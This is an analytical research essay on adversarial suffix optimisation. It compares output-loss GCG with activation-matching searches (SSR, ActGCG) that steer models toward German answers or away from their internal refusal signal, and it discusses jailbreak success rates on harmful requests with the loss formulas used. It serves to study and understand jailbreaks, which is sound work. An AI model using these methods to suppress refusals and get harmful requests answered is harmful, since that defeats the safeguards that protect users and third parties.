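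In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 kinds of jailbreak, most of them handwritten, on 352 harmful requests and four chat models. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One kind was a GCG suffix fitted separately to each request. It succeeded on about 86 per cent of requests in two Vicuna models and 59 per cent in Qwen1.5 14B, but only 13 per cent in MPT 7B, so they left it out of their further analysis of that model.

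The researchers built a harmfulness vector from the average difference in activations between harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the same words. Successful jailbreaks usually made the model's activation at the end of the prompt less similar to this vector. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and much weaker in MPT 7B. The size of the drop in similarity did not track how often a jailbreak worked. Hiding the request among several poetry tasks lowered similarity more than most methods, but it worked on only a third of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, a role-play prompt that lowered similarity relatively little worked on 97 per cent of requests. These averages come only from successful jailbreaks, so they can't show whether failed attempts lower similarity less.

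A different experiment in the same study says more about cause and effect. For each kind of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues built a steering vector from the average difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. They then added the GCG vector to the activations for plain harmful requests, with no suffix in the prompt, and used other models to judge the answers:

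| Model | Jailbroken answers with the GCG vector | With a random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 79% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 89% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 93% | 0% |

Subtracting the GCG vector had the opposite effect and stopped every previously successful jailbreak in the test sets for these three models, including the handwritten ones. Subtracting a random vector left more than half of them working. Directly adding the average internal change that these suffixes cause is thus enough to change the behaviour. That change also seems to have much in common with the change that quite different jailbreaks cause.

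Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, propose more generally that successful attacks move the representation of a harmful prompt towards those of harmless prompts. But Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Representation Engineering* (2023), which found that adversarial suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. According to Ball and colleagues, the model, Vicuna, could still tell harmful from harmless requests when a jailbreak was working, but the test covered only two kinds of jailbreak.

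The findings would be compatible if models represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" separately, so that a suffix could lower one and leave the other alone. Arditi and colleagues allow for this, saying that the meaning of their refusal direction is unclear and that it might represent harm or danger. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats harm and refusal as separate sets of features. The study used a synthetic set of harmful requests reworded to look innocent. When the models still refused these, the refusal features barely changed, but the harm features seemed to change in Gemma, and less so in Llama. The study could not make the same comparison for newly generated GCG suffixes, because GCG did not work well on either model, so it used suffixes from another collection.

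Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of several sets of requests that a model should refuse. If refusal does involve several directions, a suffix could reduce the activation along the one an experimenter measures while the model still refuses because of another.

### Does the inference work in reverse?

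All the suffixes in these experiments came from searches or people trying to change the output, so whenever a suffix worked, something inside the model had to change. The experiments show that this change has a recognisable form. In several models, the request contributes less at the template positions, and the activations move away from refusal or perceived harm.

A string that causes this internal change may not make the model comply. Searching with an output loss selects strings that change everything the answer depends on, including things nobody has measured. A lower refusal signal might be only one of several necessary changes, or a side effect of them. An activation-only objective rewards only the part the experimenter chose to measure, so the search may find a string that changes that part and nothing else.

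The patching and steering experiments come closer to testing the reverse route, from activations to behaviour, because the experimenters changed activations directly and this changed the model's behaviour. But they used activations recorded from strings that already worked. Ben-Tov and colleagues also replaced attention outputs in every layer, whereas Akar's search for German strings scores only four layers. Neither experiment tested whether a search that doesn't use the model's output can find tokens that produce a similar change.

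## Why should matching activations change what a model writes?

A language model computes its answer entirely from its activations. Suppose that two runs of the same model have identical values for every activation that later computation uses. Both runs then give the same probabilities for the first token of the answer. If they pick the same token, they also give the same probabilities for the second, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. In this limiting case, matching the activations must reproduce the behaviour.

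The first token of the answer depends only on the final vector at the last template position, so matching that vector would fix the first token's probabilities. It would not determine the second token's, because attention then brings in information from every earlier position in every layer, including the question and the string. To fix the probabilities for the whole answer, the match would have to cover all of these layers and positions.

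No string can match every activation if the target comes from a run without a string, as Akar's does. The string adds twenty positions that the target run doesn't have. Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on the string is taken from the question and the template. Real searches therefore match a few layers at a few positions, and whether the unmatched activations matter has to be tested by experiment.

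### How much can a string match?

A suffix cannot match its target activations exactly, even at a single position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, and that training does not change this. A gibberish suffix therefore cannot exactly reproduce the activations that "please answer in German" would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely moves activations to values that no prompt can produce. The proof does not cover models that store coarsely rounded numbers, though experiments on one such model agreed with it.

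An activation-only search could still succeed despite these proofs, because it only needs to get near the target. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* leaves for future work the question of how near a prompt can get to steered activations.

Matching activations very closely at every position would not be useful. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs an unknown text from its activations, one token at a time. At each position, gradient descent adjusts a soft embedding until the resulting activation is close to the recorded one. The method then looks for a real token near that embedding and checks that it reproduces the recorded activation. In the rare cases where no token passes, the method keeps the nearest one. The activations at every position therefore come close to identifying the text, and a search that had to match all of them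 could only find the text it started from.

An activation-only loss for finding new strings has to leave most of the activations unconstrained, because no new string would satisfy a loss strict enough to guarantee the behaviour. The unconstrained activations could change what the model writes, so a string that satisfies the loss may not produce the intended behaviour.

Partial matches can still work, because a small enough change in the activations makes only a small change in the scores for the next token. Suppose the model uses greedy decoding and the top token scores 4 higher than the runner-up. If the mismatch moves every score by less than 2, the model still picks the top token. But nobody can say in advance how large the mismatch in activations can be before a given model picks a different token.

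### What each loss leaves free

The table compares six losses. Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $s$ is the string, and $h_\ell$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at the last template position. $\hat v_\ell$ is a unit direction vector, $c_\ell$ is a target value the experimenter chooses, and $w_\ell$ is the weight of layer $\ell$ in the sum.

| Loss | Formula | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Output cross-entropy | $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_{<i})$ | All activations, and the answer after the target phrase $y$ |
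| One feature | $-f(x, s)$ | All other features |
| Linear probe | $-\sum_\ell w_\ell \log\big(1 - p_\ell(h_\ell)\big)$ | Any change that leaves the probe's score the same |
| Projection | $\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(c_\ell - \hat v_\ell \cdot h_\ell)^2$ | Everything at right angles to the direction |
| Cosine | $\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\big(c_\ell - \cos(h_\ell, \hat v_\ell)\big)^2$ | The length of the activation, and most of what is at right angles |
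| Full target | $\sum_\ell \sum_p \lVert h_{\ell,p} - t_{\ell,p} \rVert^2$ | Other layers and positions |

**Output cross-entropy** is the loss from the original GCG search. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which a language model agent designs new attack algorithms, calls it the "token-forcing loss" and computes it on the complete input, including the chat template. The loss doesn't constrain how the model arrives at the target phrase internally. Zou and colleagues expected the rest of the answer to follow because a string that makes the affirmative opening most likely would have put the model into a compliant "state". Using an output loss therefore also relies on an assumption about the model's internal state, which is measured only indirectly, through the opening words.

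Some searches that use activations also optimise the model's output directly. The full title of *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) refers to "activation-guided" suffixes, but the search's primary objective is the cross-entropy of a target text. The study also uses a margin loss, which pushes the score of each target token above its closest rival by a set amount. The success of a suffix from such a search is no evidence that effects carry from activations to behaviour.

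Thompson and colleagues use **one feature** as the loss, with an optional fluency penalty. The feature $f$ can be the activation of one neuron or the component of the residual stream along a chosen direction. Its value is fairly easy to raise. For 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, their search without the penalty generally moved the activations further along the direction than the highest-scoring examples in 100 million tokens of ordinary text did.

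A high activation is harder to interpret. Above an activation of 5, one neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", but many unrelated prompts could raise it to 5. A neuron in layer 3 had no clear subject even at its highest activations, where it responded to numbered list items, the word "depending" and words such as "modules". Finding a string that maximises such a neuron fixes one number but gives little evidence of how the model interprets the prompt.

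**The probe and projection losses** both belong to subspace rerouting (SSR), the method of Winninger and colleagues. Its general loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_k w_k\, d_k(h_k, E_k)$$

where $E_k$ is the region the activation should move into and $d_k$ measures how far away it still is. In the probe version, a linear classifier separates the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. It computes $W \cdot h + b$ and turns the result into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. The formula in the table works if $p$ is the probability that the prompt is harmful. (The paper prints the same formula but defines $p$ as the probability of "harmless", which would reward the wrong side and looks like a slip.) Once the probe is confident that the prompt is harmless, the loss is close to zero and the search has little reason to change anything else.

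The steering version of SSR uses the refusal direction $\hat r$. If $h^*$ is the activation for the original prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_\ell w_\ell \big((1 + a_\ell)\,\hat r_\ell \cdot h^*_\ell - \hat r_\ell \cdot h_\ell\big)^2 + \sum_\ell u_\ell\, \lVert h^*_{\ell,\perp} - h_{\ell,\perp} \rVert^2$$

The first sum sets how far the activation should lie along the refusal direction. If the original prompt has a component of 3 and $a$ is −2, the target is −3, so the goal is to reverse the refusal signal. The second sum keeps the part of the activation at right angles to that direction, marked $\perp$, unchanged. Winninger and colleagues found that the second sum contributed very little and that optimising the last token's activations was enough to produce working jailbreaks. Without the second sum, a search over that token with four target layers controls only four numbers,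 one per layer.

They also found that the direction $W$ of their trained probes was close to the refusal direction and that $b$ was close to zero, so the probe and the projection depend on nearly the same number. Minimising the probe loss moves this number well to one side of a boundary, while minimising the projection loss moves it toward a particular value.

SSR can also target attention instead of the residual stream. One version optimizes the string to draw the attention of selected heads, and another optimizes it to shrink those heads' output. The first version does not control what information the heads pick up from the string.

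The cosine loss divides the projection by the length of the activation. Akar took it from the SSR paper's code and used it for comparisons.

**The full-target loss** is the one in ActGCG, Akar's own method:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \big\lVert h_{\ell,p}(x, s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\rVert^2, \qquad t_{\ell,p} = h_{\ell,p}(x) + \alpha v_\ell$$

Gemma's template has five tokens after the user's text, including line breaks, so the loss compares 4 × 5 × 2,304 = 46,080 numbers across four layers. The search can choose only twenty tokens to control them.

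The two methods are closer than their formulas suggest. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to the target at one position splits into a part along the steering vector and a part at right angles to it:

$$\lVert h - (h^* + \alpha v) \rVert^2 = \big(\hat v \cdot h - \hat v \cdot h^* - \alpha \lVert v \rVert\big)^2 + \lVert h_\perp - h^*_\perp \rVert^2$$

These are the same two parts as in the steering version of SSR. ActGCG gives them equal weight, applies them at more positions, and shifts the activation by a fixed amount instead of a multiple of its original component. So the two methods differ mainly in how much importance they give the perpendicular part.

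### When a projection is not enough

The part of an activation outside the steering direction can also affect what the model writes. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the steering direction is (1, 0). The later layers compute $a_1 - 2a_2$, and the model answers in German if the result is positive. The target activation is (2, 0). One string reaches it exactly, and another produces (2, 2), which matches the target along the steering direction. The results are 2 and -2, so only the first string makes the model answer in German.

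Both strings produce activations with a projection of 2 on the steering direction, so a projection loss is zero for both. But the later layers compute 2 for the first string and −2 for the second, so only the first gets a German answer. A squared-distance loss ranks the strings correctly, because the squared distance to (2, 0) is 0 for the first and 4 for the second.

An experimenter could easily end up with this misleading direction. Suppose $a_2$ is close to 0 in all the example texts. The difference between the German and English averages then lies along $a_1$, and a probe that reads only $a_1$ classifies every example correctly. The mistake shows up only when a string moves $a_2$ away from 0. A search over gibberish is likely to produce activations unlike those in the examples, so high accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence that the probe will guide the search well.

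A cosine loss does better here, since the cosine with (1, 0) is 1 for the first string and about 0.71 for the second. But cosine ignores the length of an activation, so (0.2, 0) also has a cosine of 1, even though the later layers compute only 0.2 from it. A small disturbance elsewhere could make that value negative.

The squared distance also has problems, because it counts errors in all directions equally. An activation of (2, 1) has a loss of 1, but the later layers compute 0 from it, so it has lost the German signal. An activation of (5, 0) has a loss of 9, but the later layers compute 5, so the string that produces it works despite its much higher loss. Squaring also lets a few large errors dominate the total, and Akar suggests that a loss less sensitive to them might do better.

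The ideal loss would weight each error in the activations by its effect on the answer. Computing those weights requires tracing that effect through the later layers to the output, which uses the behavioural information that an activation-only objective is meant to exclude.

### Three conditions, each with its own test

For a string to change the behaviour by way of the activations it matches, three things have to be true:

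1. The string brings the activations close to the target. The test is the loss that remains at the end of the search.
2. The target activations cause the behaviour. The test is to impose them directly, with no string in the prompt, and read the answer.
3. The effect survives the later layers and everything the search did not match. The test is to generate text with the string in place.

#### Is the string close to the target?

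The loss remaining after an ActGCG search is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the plain prompt without a string is a natural one. If steering in one layer does not feed into the target for the next, the plain prompt's activations differ from the target by exactly $\alpha v_\ell$ at each template position, so its loss over $n$ template positions is $n\alpha^2 \sum_\ell \lVert v_\ell \rVert^2$. A string with a higher loss than this produces activations further from the target than those of the plain prompt.

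Akar instead reports the loss as a fraction of its value at the start of the search, when the string is a row of x's. Those x's also shift the activations, so part of the early improvement may come from undoing that shift.

Cosine similarity to the full target, which Akar also tracks, can be high even when an activation contains none of the steering vector. If the plain activation is (10, 0) and steering adds (0, 2), the plain activation already has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the target (10, 2). Reporting the error along the steering vector separately from the rest would be more informative.

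Winninger and colleagues suggest using the remaining loss to test steering vectors. If the search quickly finds a string with the same effect, the model can reach the steered state naturally, and if the loss gets stuck, it may not be able to. Finding such a string is convincing evidence, but a stuck loss is harder to interpret because GCG often misses good strings. Akar's soft strings reached lower losses than any token string, so some of the remaining error comes from the restriction to tokens or from the search over them.

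#### Does the target cause the behaviour?

Imposing the target activations directly tests the target only if the experimenter edits the same layers and positions used to compute the loss. Akar's direct test does this, and the vector worked much better for German than for getting harmful requests answered.

Many steering experiments edit more activations than an ActGCG search tries to match. Arditi and colleagues remove the refusal direction in every layer and at every token position, including those of the answer as the model writes it. An ActGCG search only tries to match activations at a few template positions, and their result does not show that a change there would be enough to stop a refusal. An edit that continues throughout the answer can keep correcting the model if it starts to return to refusing, whereas a match at the template positions affects later tokens only through their attention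 to those positions.

It also matters whether the edit adds or subtracts the direction. To show that a model can be made to refuse, Arditi and colleagues add the direction to its activations on harmless requests, at all token positions in a single layer. Even if this works, subtracting the direction on harmful requests may not produce a useful answer, since the model could stop refusing but write something vague or unrelated.

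#### Does the effect survive?

If imposing the target activations directly changes what the model writes, the English wording of the question cannot by itself explain why a string meant to match them fails. The steered run contains the same question and uses the same later layers. The run with the string differs in the string itself and in the remaining mismatch between its activations and the target.

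The string can interfere in several ways. In the layers after the last target, the template positions still draw information from the string. Each token of the answer can also attend to it in all 26 layers, and the loss did not control what information that attention carries. The search might match the German target with tokens that also suggest cooking, and the model could then write a German recipe instead of explaining autumn leaves. Winninger and colleagues noticed that long strings often changed the meaning of the request.

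The unmatched parts can also help. For example, a string may contain a fragment of a German word that later tokens attend to directly. It could then produce German answers for prompts on which the steering vector fails, or even when the search ended far from its target. Akar describes the success of direct steering as a cap on the success of the strings, which would be true if a string acted only through the activations it matches.

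A German answer doesn't prove that the matched activations caused it. To check, an experimenter could keep the string in the prompt and reset the activations at the template positions to their values from the plain question. If the answer stays German, the string is affecting it some other way. Ben-Tov and colleagues' attention-blocking experiments are a version of this test for jailbreak suffixes, though those suffixes were found using a loss on the model's output.

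### Behavioural information without a behavioural term

An activation-only search never scores the model's output, but the experiment around it usually does. Some information about the output enters through the examples, because people have to label texts as German or English, or requests as harmful or harmless, before a difference can be computed. Akar's German vector reflects the model's activations at the end of a German answer. The refusal vector uses only the requests, not the answers, so it reflects how the model represents requests that people consider harmful, and its connection to what the model writes is less direct.

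Experimenters use the model's output to choose between candidate vectors, even though the formula for each vector doesn't include it. For a model with 26 layers and five template positions, the method of Arditi and colleagues would give 130 candidates. They keep the one that best suppresses refusal when they remove it and best induces refusal when they add it, while otherwise disturbing the model little.

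Researchers often choose the target layers for their link to the output too. Winninger and colleagues estimated how much each layer of Llama 3.2 1B contributes to the score for "I", which begins its typical refusals, relative to the score for "Here". The largest shift came at the start of layer 14, and this kind of measurement guided their choice of layers. Before starting the search, they also steered the model directly to see whether the refusal direction worked and how strong the change had to be.

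One way to build the refusal direction needs no example prompts. It uses the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores to find the direction that most raises the scores of refusal tokens such as "I" and lowers those of acceptance tokens such as "Sure". An activation's projection on this direction roughly measures how much the model would favour refusal tokens over acceptance tokens if it skipped its remaining layers. A loss based on this projection is activation-only, but it is close to an output loss applied at an earlier layer.

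Akar chose layers and token positions after checking the success rates of several combinations. For German, Akar chose the strength α = 2 after trying nine values on two models and counting German answers to the 30 test prompts. Akar then used the same 30 prompts to compare ActGCG with ordinary GCG. This favours ActGCG, because the target phrase for GCG had no similar tuning. Akar acknowledges that trying several German phrases would improve the comparison.

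This kind of tuning can add a few successes by luck, but it is unlikely to explain a large effect. Picking the best of nine strengths would not make most answers German if the strings had no tendency to produce German. Akar also ran two other models at α = 2 without trying other strengths, and the method worked on those too. The tuning is a more serious concern for small differences between methods on 22 or 30 prompts.

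An experimenter can also use the model's output after the search, by generating answers with many candidate strings and keeping one that works. If each string had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten strings would work 89 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller when some requests are harder than others. In Winninger and colleagues' runs of ordinary GCG on Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose from 20 per cent for a single attempt to 53 per cent for ten. To measure how often matching activations changes the behaviour, an experimenter has to choose the string by its activation loss and count the result whether or not it is the one they wanted.

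## Can matching activations alone make a model answer in German?

In Akar's experiments, matching activations alone usually made a model answer in German. Four small models answered between 87 and 100 per cent of a set of English questions in German when given suffixes from an activation-only search.

### The set-up and the main result

Akar built the German vector from paired German and English versions of Dolly, a set of instructions and answers that Databricks released in 2023. Akar took activations from the second-to-last token of each answer and used them to compute one vector for each of four layers. Akar had first tried Turkish, but the models' Turkish seemed limited.

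The test used 30 other English questions from Dolly. A 250-step search found a separate twenty-token suffix for each question, with the target's steering strength set at α = 2. The model then answered each question with its suffix in the prompt and no changes to the model's internals.

| Model | Layers matched | German answers | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10, 14, 18, 22 of 26 | 26 of 30 | 86.7% | 70–95% |
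| Qwen3-1.7B | 10, 13, 16, 20 of 28 | 29 of 30 | 96.7% | 83–99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12, 16, 20, 24 of 28 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 89–100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14, 18, 22, 28 of 36 | 29 of 30 | 96.7% | 83–99% |

The last column gives Wilson score intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate from a small sample. The more common formula, based on the normal distribution, would give Llama's 30 out of 30 an interval of zero width, as if another 30 questions were certain to give the same result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn about this case in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals for 30 yes-or-no results contained the true rate about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for intervals from bootstrapping,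 which repeatedly resamples the data.

The intervals overlap, so the table doesn't show that the method works better on Llama than on Gemma. But even the lowest interval starts at 70 per cent, and a model normally answers an English question in English, so the effect is far too large to be explained by which questions Akar happened to pick.

These intervals don't fully cover the uncertainty from the random seed. Akar ran the search on Gemma with five seeds at each of four strengths, and α = 2 was still the best choice overall. At α = 1, storing the model's weights in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the number of German answers from 16 to 21, which Akar considers within the variation between seeds. A difference of five German answers between two single runs at that strength therefore means little.

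### What counts as a German answer?

Akar identified the language with the Python library langdetect. According to its PyPI page, langdetect can label a short or ambiguous text differently each time it runs unless the user fixes a seed. Akar also found that the library sometimes mislabels short German answers that contain English names or titles. One or two such errors could change the order of the models in the table, but they couldn't account for 26 German answers out of 30.

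A bigger gap in the test is that it ignores what the answer is about. If someone asks why leaves change colour and the model writes a fluent German paragraph about trains, the answer counts as a success. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, measures relevance as well. A second model rates each answer as irrelevant, partly relevant or clearly relevant, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the language rate $F$ and the average relevance $R$:

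$$S = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

If all the answers were in German but relevance averaged 0.5, the score would be 0.67. Akar's figures correspond to $F$ alone. They show that the strings control the language, but they don't measure how well the models still answer the question.

### How good is the target?

For Gemma, Akar also added the German vector directly to the activations at the same layers and template positions, with no suffix in the prompt. This gave German answers to 27 of the 30 questions, compared with 26 for the strings. The vector therefore causes German answers in most cases, and the strings are almost as effective. Akar reports this test only for Gemma, so we can't say whether the strings for the other three models work better or worse than the vectors they were optimised to match.

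*CLaS-Bench* provides independent evidence that a difference of averages controls language well. On Llama-3.1-8B, such a vector scored 95.4 out of 100 for German. The instruction "Respond in German" scored 70.6, and the same instruction in German scored 56.6. The questions came in 32 languages, so we can't tell from these scores how often the instruction would work on English questions alone. Still, a steering vector can switch languages more reliably than a plain request, so it is reasonable to imitate one.

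German is one of the easier cases, however. The same kind of vector scored 84.5 for Turkish, 42.1 for Kazakh, 15.6 for Maltese and 8.5 for Tibetan. For Maltese and Tibetan, even a string that matched its target perfectly would probably have little effect, because the target itself hardly works.

Akar also checked whether the vector depended on the language of the question. The original pairs differ in the language of both question and answer, so the vector might partly represent "the user wrote in German". Akar built a second vector from pairs in which the question was always in English and only the answer changed language. At α = 1, the two vectors had the same success rate on Gemma (53.3 per cent) and nearly the same on Qwen3-1.7B (80.0 per cent for the original and 83.3 per cent for the second), so the German questions were evidently not needed.

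### Comparison with other losses

Akar ran three other searches on the same 30 questions, with the same starting string and number of steps. The first used ordinary GCG to look for a string that would make the model begin with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:". The other two used the cosine loss from the code for subspace rerouting (SSR). One computed the loss only at the last token of the prompt, as the original code does, and the other computed it at all the template positions.

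| Loss | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Output loss (GCG) | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| Cosine, last token | 40.0% | not reported |
| Cosine, template positions | 53.3% | not reported |
| Full activation target (ActGCG) | 86.7% | 96.7% |

ActGCG's advantage over ordinary GCG is clear on Gemma but uncertain on Qwen. On Gemma, the gap is 15 questions. Both methods faced the same questions, so the comparison depends on those where only one succeeded. In the arrangement least favourable to ActGCG, it alone succeeded on 19 questions and GCG alone on four. Fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven only about three times in a thousand. On Qwen, the gap is four questions, and chance would produce a gap that large at least 12 per cent of the time.

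Even on Gemma, the comparison shows only that ActGCG beats GCG when GCG uses this one untuned phrase. GCG might have done much better with another opening, especially one that was shorter or more like Gemma's usual answers.

GCG may have done badly because the search failed to make the phrase probable, or because Gemma wrote the phrase and then continued in English. Checking the final output loss and the failed answers would distinguish these cases.

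The target phrase may also be too narrow. If a string made Gemma explain autumn leaves in perfect German but start with "Blätter" (leaves), the output loss would still be high, and the search might discard the string. The activation target doesn't specify any wording, so it may be closer to German in general.

The cosine results are easier to interpret, because the second variant reads the same positions as ActGCG and differs mainly in its loss. It succeeded on ten fewer questions. This fits the earlier argument that a loss should also control the part of the activation outside the steering direction, but it isn't a clean test, because cosine also ignores the activation's length. There is also some doubt about the settings, because Akar lists α = 2 for the comparison and a cosine can't exceed 1. If the code used 2 as its target cosine, the search could not reach its target and only pushed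 the cosine as high as it could.

### Why does a stronger target help?

On Gemma, lowering α from 2 to 1 reduced the success rate of the token strings from 86.7 to 53.3 per cent. Either the weaker vector is not enough to make Gemma write German, or the strings don't get close enough to the target. Soft strings help to separate these explanations. Akar fitted soft strings of 20 vectors to the same targets with 150 steps of gradient descent:

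| Model | Strength α | Token string | Soft string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

At α = 1, the soft strings made Gemma answer 29 of the 30 questions in German. The weaker target is therefore strong enough to produce German answers, and the token strings probably failed because they didn't match it well. The soft strings also beat adding the vector directly at α = 2 by one or two questions. This is weak evidence that they work better, but direct steering clearly isn't a strict upper limit.

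With Qwen at α = 2, the soft strings did much worse than the token strings, even though Akar found that soft strings reached a lower loss than any token string. Many of the failures were empty answers. Akar thinks the vector was too strong and pushed the activations to extreme values from which Qwen could not produce text. If so, the token strings may have worked better because they matched the target less closely.

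A simple model shows how this could happen. Let $c$ be how far a string moves the activation along the steering vector, measured in lengths of that vector. Suppose that moving the activation by $c$ also causes some unwanted change at right angles to the vector, which adds $kc^2$ to the loss. The search then minimises

$$(\alpha - c)^2 + k c^2,$$

and the minimum is at $c = \alpha/(1+k)$. If $k = 1$ for token strings, they cover only half the distance: 0.5 at α = 1 and 1 at α = 2. If $k = 0.1$ for soft strings, they cover about 0.9 and 1.8. A model that writes German at around 1 and breaks down near 2 would then show the pattern in Qwen's results. Gemma would show the same rise for token strings but seems to tolerate a stronger push.

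The values of $k$ are invented, and the model leaves out the fact that searches get stuck. But an experimenter could test its prediction by measuring how far each finished string moved the activations along the vector. The model also implies that the best α for a string needn't be the best α for adding the vector directly, because when the search is imperfect, a target set too far along the vector can bring the activations to about the right place.

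### Rounding and starting points

Akar fitted soft strings, which match the targets very well, and rounded each of their vectors to the nearest token. None of the resulting strings produced a German answer. ActGCG found working strings for most of the same questions, so this result doesn't mean that no tokens could have worked.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports a similar problem with soft strings trained for other purposes on six models. Between 84 and 100 per cent of the trained vectors were still closest to their starting token, although in five of the models the typical vector's cosine similarity to that token had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.34. Rounding such a string would mostly restore the starting text. If the same happened in Akar's test, rounding discarded nearly everything the fitting had achieved.

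Rounding trained soft vectors to their nearest tokens can keep most of their benefit, as *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found in a model that handles both images and text. The outcome probably depends on the model, the task and how far the vectors have moved from any real token, so Akar's zero for these German strings is not a general rule.

Akar also tried starting the token search from "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's. This made no difference on Gemma or Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, the number of German answers fell from 29 to 27, and on Qwen3-4B from 29 to 28. In *Prompts have evil twins*, a good starting text usually produced a closer match, but here the success rates were already so high that there was little room for improvement. The instruction is also only four words long, so unless Akar padded it to twenty tokens, the search had far fewer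 tokens to change.

The success rate of the instruction on its own would be a useful comparison, because a user who only wants German answers doesn't need a gibberish string if the instruction works as well.

### Matching more positions

Matching more activations might be expected to bring the behaviour closer to that of the steered model. Akar tested this with prefixes, since a string placed before the question can also change the activations at the question's own tokens. One set of prefixes had a target that covered only the template positions, and the other had a target that covered the question as well. All the results are for Gemma:

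| Positions in the target | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 16.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Question and template | 23.3% | 33.3% | 30.0% |

The larger target did much worse at α = 2 and α = 3, but at α = 1 the difference was only two questions. One likely reason is that the same few prefix tokens have to match activations at more positions. If the question has 15 tokens and the template five, three quarters of the positions in the loss belong to the question. The search may then accept a swap that improves the match at the question but worsens it at the template, directly before the answer. Adding the vector at the question's tokens may also make the target itself worse. Steering those positions directly, without a prefix, would test this.

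*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* describes a more extreme case. The study steered prompts towards an "evil" persona or away from refusal, then picked the token at each position whose activation was closest to the steered one. In most cases this reconstructed the original prompt, even though its activations lacked the part that mattered for the behaviour, and the model gave its normal, unsteered answer.

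That procedure had to match every position and couldn't make the prompt longer. Akar's suffixes add twenty tokens and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the search for them is less constrained.

Even with the template-only target, the best prefixes produced German for 20 questions, and the suffixes did so for 26. A prefix also changes how the model processes the question, which may disturb the activations at the template positions in ways that are hard to control.

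### From the strings back to a vector

Akar's final German test bears on whether the strings work through the activations that the search tried to match or by some other route. For each of the 30 questions, Akar took the finished suffix for Gemma and measured how much it changed the activations at the template positions in the four target layers:

$$r_\ell = h_\ell(x, s) - h_\ell(x)$$

Akar then removed the suffix and added this recovered vector to the activations. One version used each question's own vector, and the other used the average of all 30.

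| Recovered vector | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the question's own suffix | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Average over all 30 suffixes | 66.7% | 80.0% |

All four versions made Gemma write German for at least half the questions, with no suffix in the prompt. A good part of the effect therefore passes through the positions and layers in the loss. This is better evidence that effects carry from activations to behaviour than the success of the suffixes alone.

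The recovered vectors don't account for all of the suffixes' effect, though. At α = 1, a question's own vector should restore roughly the change that its suffix made, but the vectors produced only 15 German answers, compared with 26 for the suffixes. Part of the reason could be that the change in layer 14 already includes the consequences of the change in layer 10, so adding the vectors in both layers counts some of the effect twice. But if the added vectors had been too large, doubling them should have reduced the number of German answers, and it instead rose to 19. The suffixes more likely have some further effect through layers that the loss ignored, or through the answer's attention to the suffix itself.

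Two studies of how prompts relate to steering suggest why a fixed vector would miss part of a prompt's effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes the effect of an added prompt as a change to the activations at each token of the answer. That change depends on the added prompt, the original question and the answer so far, whereas Akar's vectors act only at the template positions. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that adding the right vector at one existing position can have exactly the same effect on an attention calculation as inserting another token. But the right vector depends on which activation is attending, and a change in one layer can alter the calculation in the next, so the proof does not imply that one vector per layer could replace twenty tokens for a whole answer.

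The average vector did better than the individual ones at both strengths. A single suffix might move the activations towards German but also towards an unrelated subject that its tokens suggest. Averaging over 30 suffixes cancels much of what is specific to each and keeps what they share, which is also why the original German vector is an average over many pairs of texts. The average includes the suffix for the question being tested, but that suffix contributes only a thirtieth of it.

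At α = 2, the average recovered vector produced 24 German answers, close to the 27 from the original vector. Akar takes this as evidence that suffixes and steering vectors are equivalent. For German on Gemma, their effects on the output language are at least partly interchangeable. They could still produce German in different ways, and a simple first check would be to compare the directions of the recovered and original vectors.

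## Does lowering the internal refusal signal make a model comply?

In Akar's experiments, lowering the refusal signal usually stopped the model from refusing, but often did not make it comply. With suffixes from an activation-only search, 20 of Gemma-2-2B's 22 answers to harmful requests contained no stock refusal phrase, but a classifier judged that only six of the 22 carried out the request.

### Results on 22 harmful requests

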